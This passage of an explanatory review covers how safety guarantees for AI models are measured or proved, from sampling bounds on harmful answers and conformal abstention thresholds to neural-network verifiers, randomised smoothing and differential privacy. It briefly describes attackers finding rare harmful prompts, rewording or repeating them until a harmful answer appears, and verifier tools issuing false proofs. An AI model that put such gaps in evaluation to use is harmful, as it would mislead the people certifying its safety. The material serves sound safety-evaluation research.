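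Sampling one answer per prompt and counting the leaks instead gave an interval of 94% to 99% for keeping the address private. The paper attributes this to the count reflecting the model's default way of choosing tokens, whereas BEAVER considers everything the model could generate. Ordinary users might therefore rarely see a leak that would be common under other settings.

### A lower bound on harm by proof

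*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The method treats the model's possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it. Once an answer becomes harmful, every continuation of it counts as harmful too.

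Suppose a model starts its answer with "Sure" 2% of the time, follows "Sure" with "here" 10% of the time, and follows "Sure here" with a dangerous instruction 5% of the time. That branch has a probability of $0.02 \times 0.10 \times 0.05$, or 0.01%. If a search finds another harmful branch with a probability of 0.003%, the chance of a harmful answer is at least 0.013%, because unexplored branches can only add to the total.

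The tree is far too large to search completely, so Nazeri and colleagues first search branches where the model's internal activity resembles its activity during harmful answers. If this resemblance is a poor guide, the search will find less harm and the bound will be looser, but it will still be valid because the total includes only branches that the judge rated harmful.

In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and fairly random token choices, they proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 0.00004%. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, so its lower bound was zero and its upper bound was 5.2%, which corresponds to about 69 harmless answers. The true probability could be anywhere between the proved lower bound and the sampling upper bound, which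 differ by a factor of more than 100,000. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the best proved lower bound in a similar experiment was about 3 in 100 trillion.

Bounds this small are valid but unlikely to affect a decision, though a larger bound could show that a model is too dangerous for some use. The upper bound the regulator needs still came from sampling.

### Estimates of rare outputs

Rare failures are hard to measure because a test of reasonable size may not contain any. Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. Llama looked about as safe as Qwen2.5 7B at first, but less safe after 1,000 answers per request.

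To avoid taking 10,000 samples every time, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, sample from that, and correct for the difference. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $x$, and $q(x)$ is the probability that the unsafe version does, the estimate from $k$ samples is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

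where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as one-thousandth of a harmful answer. This gave results close to those of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The estimate is correct on average, but it is not a bound. Suppose the original model has two rare kinds of harmful answer and the unsafe version produces only one of them often. Most samples will miss the other kind, so the estimate will usually be too low, and there would be no way to tell from the results.

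Nazeri and colleagues make the same criticism of two earlier approaches, saying that both give estimates without theoretical guarantees. Wu and Hilton estimate how often prompts from a given distribution lead to a rare output. Jones and colleagues, at Anthropic, use the worst results in a small test to forecast the worst results when a model handles far more queries.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers, for example, the method finds the length that only the longest 10% of answers exceed, then generates more prompts that lead to answers above that length. It repeats this with the longest 10% of the new answers. If 25% of the answers in the third round are extremely long, the estimate is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.25$, or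 0.25%. The method worked on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts come from a mathematical construction that turns random numbers into tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Such estimates can still be useful for comparing models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that models with over 99.9% accuracy differed by up to 2.4 times in their estimated failure rates, a difference that an ordinary test could easily miss. A developer deciding which model to improve may need only this comparison, but the hospital would need a bound.

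### Setting a threshold for when to answer

A hospital that finds the error rate too high could let the model handle only the cases where it seems confident, and pass the rest to staff. Conformal risk control is a way to choose the confidence threshold so that the error rate stays below a target.

Wang and colleagues use it to filter answers. Their system generates several answers to a question and discards those with high uncertainty scores. The risk is that it throws away all the correct ones. To set the threshold, they take $N$ questions with known answers, for which the system has produced at least one correct answer, and choose the strictest threshold that satisfies

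$$\frac{\text{number of questions that lose every correct answer}+1}{N+1} \le \beta,$$

where $\beta$ is the target. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next question will be a failure. With 199 questions and a 5% target, the filter may fail on at most nine of them.

The system must also generate enough answers for at least one to be correct, and Wang and colleagues use a Clopper–Pearson bound to decide how many. With a 5% risk allowed at each stage, the guaranteed maximum failure rate was 9.75%. The measured failure rates for five models on trivia questions were between 7.7% and 8.9%, so the guarantee was fairly tight.

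Other versions let the model abstain. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, looks for a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target among the answers the model gives, with a stated confidence. The method starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it step by step until the upper bound on the error rate exceeds the target. At 90% confidence, the simplest of Kotte's bounds gives an upper bound of 9.9% for 1,000 answers with 6% errors, just under a 10% target.

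Kotte also gives the minimum share of cases on which the model must abstain. Let $\mu$ be the error rate if it answers everything, and let $\alpha$ be the target, with $\mu$ above $\alpha$. If the model abstains on a share $a$ of cases, the errors among its answers can make up at most $\alpha(1-a)$ of all cases, and the errors it avoids at most $a$. Together they must account for all of $\mu$, so

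$$\mu \le \alpha(1-a)+a, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad a \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

If a model is wrong in 240 cases out of 1,000 and the target error rate among its answers is 10%, it must abstain on at least 156 cases. That would leave 84 errors among 844 answers, but only if the model would have been wrong in all 156 cases. Real confidence scores don't separate wrong answers from right ones that well, so the model will usually have to abstain more often. On one set of factual questions, models were wrong about 80% of the time, so any method would have had to abstain on at least 78% of the questions to meet a 10% target.

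A small sample can also prevent certification. Shen tested 11 small models on two sets of questions, using 200 questions each time to choose the threshold. With a 20% error target, only three of the 22 pairs of model and question set received a certified threshold, and with a 10% target none did. One of the three had an error rate of 8.1% on the remaining questions, so it would have met the stricter target. Two hundred questions were too few to show this, because even without a correction for trying several thresholds, 16 errors in 200 (8%) give an upper bound of about 12%.

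### When the guarantees no longer apply

A bound from sampling applies only to the distribution that the samples came from. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and tested them on another, in cases where the model's overall error rate was above the target. The error rate with the transferred threshold exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't fix this, although it helped when the change was gradual. The hospital would face the same problem if it replaced its pharmacy software, since the old sample would no longer represent the repairs it needed.

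An attacker can cause a worse change by choosing the input. Suppose one prompt always makes the model cause harm, but ordinary users type it only once in ten million queries. It adds only one in ten million to the average failure rate, so a test with three million prompts would probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a prompt, with no attempt to defeat the safety training, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The attacker can also repeat a prompt until a rare harmful answer appears.

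Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer. This sampling guards against an attacker only if the attacker's changes to the input are small.

The judge can also be wrong, and a larger sample won't correct its errors. If a judge detects only half of all failures, a bound of 0.3% on the rate of detected failures means a bound of 0.6% on the true failure rate. If it never detects some kind of failure, the sample gives no bound on that kind. Chaudhary and colleagues accept that their results depend on the judge's accuracy, but treat improving the judge as a separate problem.

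Even a proved bound depends on the judge that labels the outputs. In three of their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained certain words. In one of these, about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, some of the answers counted as harmful warned that this was illegal and then named a common networking package. The proved bound therefore applies to the probability of those words appearing, which may be quite different from the probability of harm.

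Shen found a scoring fault that could have produced a convincing false certificate. Shen used a version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in which the correct answer came first in all 817 questions. A program that always chose the first option would have scored 100%, and the exact bound would have certified it as at least 99.6% accurate. After Shen shuffled the options, the same strategy scored 24.8%.

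## Bounds from mathematical analysis of the network

A random sample can easily miss the one input that an attacker would choose. Mathematical analysis avoids this by working out what a network could produce over a whole region of inputs, without testing each one.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Imagine a network with two inputs. The first, $x_1$, lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second, $x_2$, lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The output is

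$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common building block of neural networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

The simplest way to bound the output is interval propagation, which follows the range of possible values through the network one operation at a time:

1. $x_1+x_2$ lies between 0.4 + 0.1 and 0.6 + 0.3, which is 0.5 to 0.9.
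2. $x_1-x_2$ lies between 0.4 − 0.3 and 0.6 − 0.1, which is 0.1 to 0.5.
3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes neither of them.
4. $y$ lies between 0.5 − 0.5 and 0.9 − 0.1, which is 0 to 0.8.

The range from 0 to 0.8 is sound, because no permitted input can produce an output outside it, but it is loose. Neither ReLU changes its input here, so $y = (x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2) = 2x_2$, and its true range is 0.2 to 0.6.

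To get an output of 0, the sum would have to be 0.5, which requires $x_1$ to be 0.4. The difference would also have to be 0.5, which requires $x_1$ to be 0.6. No input can meet both requirements, but interval propagation does not account for the fact that the two terms share $x_1$.

Sampling, by contrast, gives a range narrower than the true one. Nine random inputs would typically give outputs from about 0.24 to 0.56. An evaluator who had both results, but not the exact answer, would know that the highest possible output is between 0.56 and 0.8.

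Now suppose that the network is safe only if $y$ never exceeds 0.75. In fact $y$ never does, but interval propagation can't prove it, because its upper bound is 0.8. One remedy is to split the region in two. The same four steps give a range of 0.1 to 0.7 both when $x_1$ is between 0.4 and 0.5 and when it is between 0.5 and 0.6, which proves that the network is safe. Each further halving of the pieces halves the looseness of the bounds.

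Splitting works well with two inputs, but even a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072, and halving the range of each would produce $2^{3072}$ pieces. Better verifiers therefore track how each value depends on the inputs. In the example, $x_1$ would then cancel out, giving the exact range. The bounds still become somewhat loose when a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, because these methods then enclose the bent ReLU function between two straight lines.

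### Exact verification and the ACAS Xu networks

A verifier can remove the remaining looseness by treating the two sides of each ReLU's bend separately: on one side the ReLU passes its input on, and on the other it outputs zero. Once the verifier has assigned every ReLU to a side, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can determine whether any input breaks the rule. But a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations to check, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

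Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program, Reluplex, avoids checking most of the combinations. It searches for an input that breaks the rule, letting some ReLUs temporarily have wrong values and then repairing them. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

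Reluplex was tested on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. The original design looked up advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Forty-five networks with 300 ReLUs each could replace the table and take up less than three megabytes in total. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn in either direction.

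Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if every encounter had gone well, the binomial bound would still allow a failure rate of up to two in a million, and it would apply only to encounters like those in the simulation. Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out certain mistakes for every input in a region.

One rule required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The proofs took a total of about four and a half days of computing. Another proof took 50 hours for a single network.

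Reluplex also found a fault in one network. When the aircraft were far apart vertically and the previous advice was "weak left", the network was supposed to repeat that advice or report that the way was clear, but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. Signs of this discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

However, breaking a rule was not always a fault. Another rule required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the other aircraft was distant and slow. Reluplex correctly found that 35 of 36 networks broke this rule, but the rule was stricter than necessary. The violations later turned out to be acceptable because the networks were biased towards repeating their previous advice.

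The time required also depends on the size of the region. Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that small changes to one particular input would not alter the advice. Allowing changes ten times as large raised the time to about four hours.

### What verifiers can handle now

Verification has become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which 13 tools tried to prove or refute thousands of rules. The ACAS Xu part had 186 cases, each with a 116-second limit. Three tools settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47.

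The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds that track dependence on the inputs with selective splitting, and runs on graphics processors. Its results vary widely between kinds of network:

| Network | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
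| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16, a large photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a verifier can prove. VGG-16 has by far the most parameters, but α,β-CROWN proved all of its cases. Some of these cases allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but contain more kinds of nonlinear operation. α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their cases undecided, even though the transformers have only two or three layers and their designers had already simplified them to make verification easier.

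The percentages don't carry over to ordinary test images either, because the people who set the problems chose difficult ones. For CIFAR-100, they removed images that a basic method could prove safe. For the transformers, they also removed images that an attack could break.

The sentence classifiers come closest to the language models discussed so far, but the proofs don't cover a language model. A separate model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that reads the list. Each case covers a box of lists that includes several rewordings of a sentence. It also includes lists that may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be impossible for a user to type.

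### Certifying by adding noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the difficulty of analysing a large network by treating it as a black box. It takes the network's most common answer over many noisy copies of an image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how large a change to the image the smoothed classifier can withstand.

Suppose that the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and that the network calls a noisy copy "cat" with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half. The smoothed classifier will then answer "cat" for every altered image within a distance of

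$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a radius of 1 covers an attacker changing one pixel by 255 or a thousand pixels by 8 each.

The proof asks how quickly "cat" could lose its majority. Moving the image a distance $d$ also moves its cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds still overlap. In the worst case, a straight boundary separates "cat" from everything else, and the attacker moves directly towards it. The probability of "cat" then falls to

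$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a change of 0.5 could reduce $p$ from 99% to about 91%, and a change of 1.16 could reduce it to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also showed that nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone, because some classifier with the same $p$ would fail just beyond this one.

Because $p$ isn't known exactly in practice, Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and calculated a lower bound on $p$ with 99.9% confidence, using the same kind of binomial bound as before. If 99,000 copies agreed, the certified radius would be about 1.15. With only 100 copies, of which 99 agreed, it would drop to about 0.67. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, the radius couldn't exceed about 1.9, although no change to the image can affect a classifier that always gives the same answer. The theorem is exact, but the bound on $p$ comes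 from sampling, so the certificate for each image has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. A company that certifies it but deploys the original network to save time has no guarantee for the network it deploys. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large photo collection, took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction without a certificate.

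Adding noise makes images harder to recognise, so a stronger guarantee usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with a classifier that was 67% accurate on unaltered images. At a radius of 3, they certified 12% with a classifier that used more noise and was 44% accurate. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports better figures for a newer method, with 32.7% of ImageNet images certified at a radius of 1.5 and 72.3% accuracy on unaltered images.

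### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Papers on image classifiers often report clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), accuracy under attack, and certified accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports all three and measures accuracy under attack with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses accuracy under attack as an upper bound on the accuracy that exact verification could certify.

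The gap between attacked and certified accuracy consists of the undecided images, so either a better attack or a better proof could narrow it.

Attacked accuracy can't be lower than certified accuracy if both are measured on the same images with the same limit on changes, and the verifier is sound. If a paper reports 60% attacked accuracy and 65% certified accuracy, at least one of those conditions was not met.

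Of the 200 CIFAR-100 cases in the competition, α,β-CROWN broke 33 and proved 127 safe, so the true share of safe cases is between 63.5% and 83.5%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a standard attack, also broke 33. More sophisticated search apparently broke no additional cases, which suggests that many of the 40 undecided cases are safe but hard to prove.

The designers of another set of problems for the competition ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the clean accuracy, the certified accuracy and the share of images on which time ran out. Adding the last two gives the highest worst-case accuracy still possible, assuming that the verifier settled every other image:

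| Images and largest change per colour value | Network | Clean | Certified | Out of time | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 out of 255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 out of 255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 out of 255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 out of 255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |

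For the first network, tiny changes reduce accuracy by at least 11 percentage points, and possibly by up to 6.6 more. The wide version has a lower certified accuracy, but its true figure could be as high as 74.6%, so it might be the more robust of the two. These figures don't settle which design is more robust, but a buyer who needs a guarantee should still prefer the standard version.

The third row has a gap of only 1.3 points, so its figures are the most precise. But they describe a weak network, which gets 43% of unaltered images wrong, and nearly two-thirds wrong in the worst case.

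### Proofs based on understanding the network

The proofs so far treat a network as a long series of operations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten the proof by first working out from the network's weights what algorithm it had learned, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had a single layer. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can try them all and find the exact accuracy. Each extra number would multiply the number of possible inputs by 64, and four was the longest list for which they could feasibly do this.

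The networks gave more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copied the number that received the most attention. A proof that uses knowledge of this simple method needs to check far fewer cases. One version checks only lists containing at most three different numbers, assumes the worst-case order, and extends the result to all other lists.

| Proof | Average proved accuracy | Operations |
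|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Separate the network's main parts | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also use the explanation of how those parts work | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one technique for tightening the bound | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes even less computation, but its bound is much looser. Some other short proofs gave lower bounds of less than 0.001%, which are true but useless. All of these are lower bounds on average accuracy over every possible input, so unlike a test score they involve no sampling error.

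Gross and colleagues trace much of the looseness to what they call structureless errors. The explanation captures most of what each part of a network does, and these errors are the remainder, which looks like random noise. If we don't know how the noise in different parts is related, a proof has to cover the worst case, in which all of it pushes towards the wrong answer. For ten parts that each contribute an error of 0.1, the worst-case total is 1, whereas the total would typically be about 0.3 if the errors had random directions. Interval propagation loosened the bound in the two-input example for the same reason, because it ignored how the terms were related.

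A better explanation of the network gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length, so researchers can use the bound to judge the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the method to small networks that learn to combine mathematical objects such as permutations. It converts its own explanation and earlier ones into proofs, and argues that the earlier explanations missed part of what the networks do.

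These are still toy problems. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the need to write proofs by hand as the main obstacle to handling larger models. It explores using a sparse crosscoder, a tool that automatically looks for features shared between layers, to supply the explanation. Even if this works, larger models will have more layers in which unexplained errors can accumulate.

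### A proved cap on privacy leakage

Some proofs are about the training procedure rather than the finished network. Differential privacy is the main example. Cohen and colleagues recount that an early guarantee for randomised smoothing used inequalities from differential privacy.

Suppose the hospital lets a company train a model on its patient records. A patient may worry that someone could work out from the model whether their record was included. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of records that differ by one record, and let $M$ be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. In its simplest form, differential privacy requires that for every possible set of results $S$,

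$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S).$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that including one patient's record hardly changes which models training is likely to produce. If an attacker starts out 50% sure that the record was included, then with $\varepsilon = 2$ nothing they learn from the model can make them more than 88% sure. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is about 52%.

The company can do this by limiting how much any single record changes each training step, then adding random noise to the step. The proof adds up the possible leakage over all the steps. The proof doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so it works equally well for a large model. The noise may make that model less accurate, however. Many systems use a slightly weaker definition that allows a small extra probability $\delta$ on the right-hand side.

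An audit approaches $\varepsilon$ from below by attacking the training procedure. The auditor might train 1,000 models with a particular record and 1,000 without it, then try to tell which are which. Suppose the attack claims to find the record in 300 of the models that used it and in 100 of those that didn't. The ratio is 3, which suggests an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\ln 3$, or 1.1. After allowing for sampling error with exact binomial bounds, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the first rate is at least 27.2% and the second at most 12.0%. The measured minimum is therefore

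$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{0.272}{0.120}\approx 0.8.$$

If the company has proved that $\varepsilon$ is at most 2, its true value is between 0.8 and 2. A better attack might raise the minimum, and a better proof might lower the maximum. If the audit had given a minimum of 3, the proof or the training program would almost certainly contain a mistake. An audit is therefore useful even when a proof exists.

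The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a patient has 20 records and each is protected with $\varepsilon = 2$, the simplest bound for the whole patient is $\varepsilon = 40$, which offers no meaningful protection. Differential privacy also doesn't keep a fact secret if it appears in many patients' records, because the model could learn it without any one patient's data.

### How certificates go wrong

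A proof about a network usually treats the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. Two machines can run the same network and get slightly different outputs if they add the numbers in a different order.

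Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. The program regularly measured the accumulated error and recalculated its equations if the error grew too large. They say this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness, so even the ACAS Xu proofs were not fully rigorous. A verifier can avoid the problem by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT, one of the tools that settled every ACAS Xu case in 2026, is designed to stay sound under rounding on ordinary processors.

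Rounding also makes it hard to tell whether a counterexample is real. In the two-input network, $y$ never exceeds 0.6, but a computer might calculate 0.6000001 for one input. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that came close enough to breaking the rule. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove a rule while another refuted it, and the judges could count both answers as correct.

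The 2026 judges required each counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted region and ran every counterexample through the same reference software. If the output missed the rule's limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the judges did not use that counterexample to reject another tool's proof. The reference software also rounds, so a borderline answer could change on a different machine.

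Ordinary programming mistakes can be more serious than rounding. The judges recorded 955 incorrect or missing counterexamples and false proofs for Agate, an unfinished tool whose author blamed a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such errors. α,β-CROWN had one, on a set of problems in which its own developers had hidden counterexamples to expose unsound tools. These totals combine invalid counterexamples, which waste time, with false proofs, which are more serious because they could lead someone to use an unsafe system.

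The judges can usually catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received full marks, but the designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so the test was unlikely to expose a false proof. The results therefore can't show whether ACT's score reflects a real advance or a bug.

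SobolBox, another entrant, samples the network's outputs in search of the most extreme ones, and reports that a rule holds if none of the outputs it finds break it. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". In the two-input example, a search that found outputs only up to 0.56 would wrongly confirm that $y$ never exceeds 0.58. On one set of image-generation problems, SobolBox received credit for nine proofs, one more than the winner, and penalties for two other answers.

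A more reliable approach is to make each tool write out a proof that a much simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a long-term goal for the competition. Checkable proofs would be particularly useful for tools such as Vibecheck, which came second with no recorded errors. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If an independent checker had confirmed the proof, a buyer would not have to trust Vibecheck's code or the AI that wrote it.

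## What cannot be proved about large general-purpose models

Even a verifier with no bugs couldn't give the regulator what it wants most, a proof that a language model can't help anyone break into the hospital's network. Four obstacles stand in the way:

- The network is too large for current methods.
- Nobody has an exact specification of "help".
- The outcome depends on people, tools and other software that no one has modelled.
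- Some questions about programs have no general method of solution.

Better tools could help a lot with size and somewhat with specifications and surroundings. They can't overturn the theorems behind the remaining obstacle, but those theorems matter less than they seem to.

### Size

The best verifier of 2026 often could neither prove nor disprove properties of vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about a million times larger.

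The set of inputs is also far bigger. Each of the verifier's cases covered small changes to one picture, but the regulator cares about every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4699}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens, so a proof would have to rely on the network's structure instead of checking every prompt. Compact proofs do this for tiny transformers, but the bounds are looser.

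No known result rules out a short proof about a large network. Exact verification is NP-complete, but that describes the worst case, and a given trained network may be much easier to verify. A network may also never give a particular answer even though every proof of this is too long to find.

### Abilities without a specification

A verifier can check an aircraft's control system against the written specification that engineers built it to, but language models have no such specification. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers train these models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next token, and discover their capabilities afterwards.

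A regulator trying to write the missing specification might start with "the model never produces text that helps somebody design a weapon", but whether a text helps depends on who reads it. A page about growing bacteria may be decisive for one reader and useless to a microbiologist who already knows it. An exact definition would have to compare what each person could achieve with and without the model, and cover an attacker who splits one forbidden question into twenty harmless ones.

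The regulator could use a proxy that is easier to define, such as a list of forbidden phrases. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can match people's judgement in ordinary cases and then fail once a system is optimised against it. The regulator could instead learn the specification from human judgements, but several conflicting definitions often fit the data equally well, however much data there is.

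Some dangerous abilities are easier to specify. One proposed example is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, where the specification could be a list of genetic sequences. No such list exists for pathogens that nobody has designed yet, which are the ones a capable model might help design.

AI tools could draft definitions and look for cases where two of them conflict. But people would still have to decide which definition was right, and no proof can show that a definition matches what they meant.

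### People, tools and other software

An agreed definition of harm would not be enough to prove that a model's output is safe, because most of the harm would happen outside the model. A command that does nothing on one network might open the patient database on another. A verifier also needs a description of where the output goes and what happens next.

That description has to include people, whom nobody can predict accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. For example, a proof might show that no attacker can reach the hospital's records as long as staff never share passwords. If the set also includes staff who do share them, the proof may fail. A larger set is less likely to leave out what the staff really do, but if it is large enough, nothing can be proved safe.

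Software and hardware can also differ from the description. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. Lee and colleagues note that many organisations use models owned by other companies, which may update them without notice. After such an update, the hospital would have a proof about a model it no longer uses.

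Better tools would make such descriptions easier to build and check, but they can't supply facts that nobody knows yet, such as which hacking tools people will write next year.

### Why undecidability is less of an obstacle

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to nearly every question about what programs do.

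For example, suppose a checker could determine whether any given program will ever delete the patient database. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P without access to the database and then deletes the database. The new program deletes the database if and only if P stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

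The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it still allows proofs about individual programs. For example, we can easily prove that a program which prints "hello" and ends will never delete a database. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "unknown", as sound verifiers do. A developer who uses such a checker can keep only the software for which it finds a proof.

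People have formally verified important software. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, cites seL4, the core of an operating system. In a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

The theorem doesn't apply to a language model reading a prompt of limited length. The calculation is finite, so a computer could in principle settle any exact question about it by trying all $10^{4699}$ prompts, though that is far too many to try in practice. Undecidability becomes relevant for agents with unlimited time and memory, but a developer can avoid it by limiting how long the agent runs.

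### What a transformer cannot do in one pass

Theory does give some upper limits on what transformers can do. A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel, one layer at a time. A longer input adds parallel work but no layers, so the number of consecutive steps stays the same.

This is a handicap for problems that seem to need more steps as they get longer. Suppose someone has five cups in a row and a list of instructions for rearranging them. To find out where each cup ends up, they would follow the instructions one by one. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that every problem a transformer of fixed depth and limited precision can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and moderate size whose gates take a majority vote. Most experts believe that the cup problem lies outside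 TC⁰. If so, no such transformer can solve it in one pass for lists of every length.

The theorem is of limited use to a regulator. Nobody has proved that the cup problem is outside TC⁰, so the limit depends on a conjecture. The theorem also doesn't give the length of list at which a particular model will fail. A network can combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 instructions, so a model with dozens of layers might handle quite long lists.

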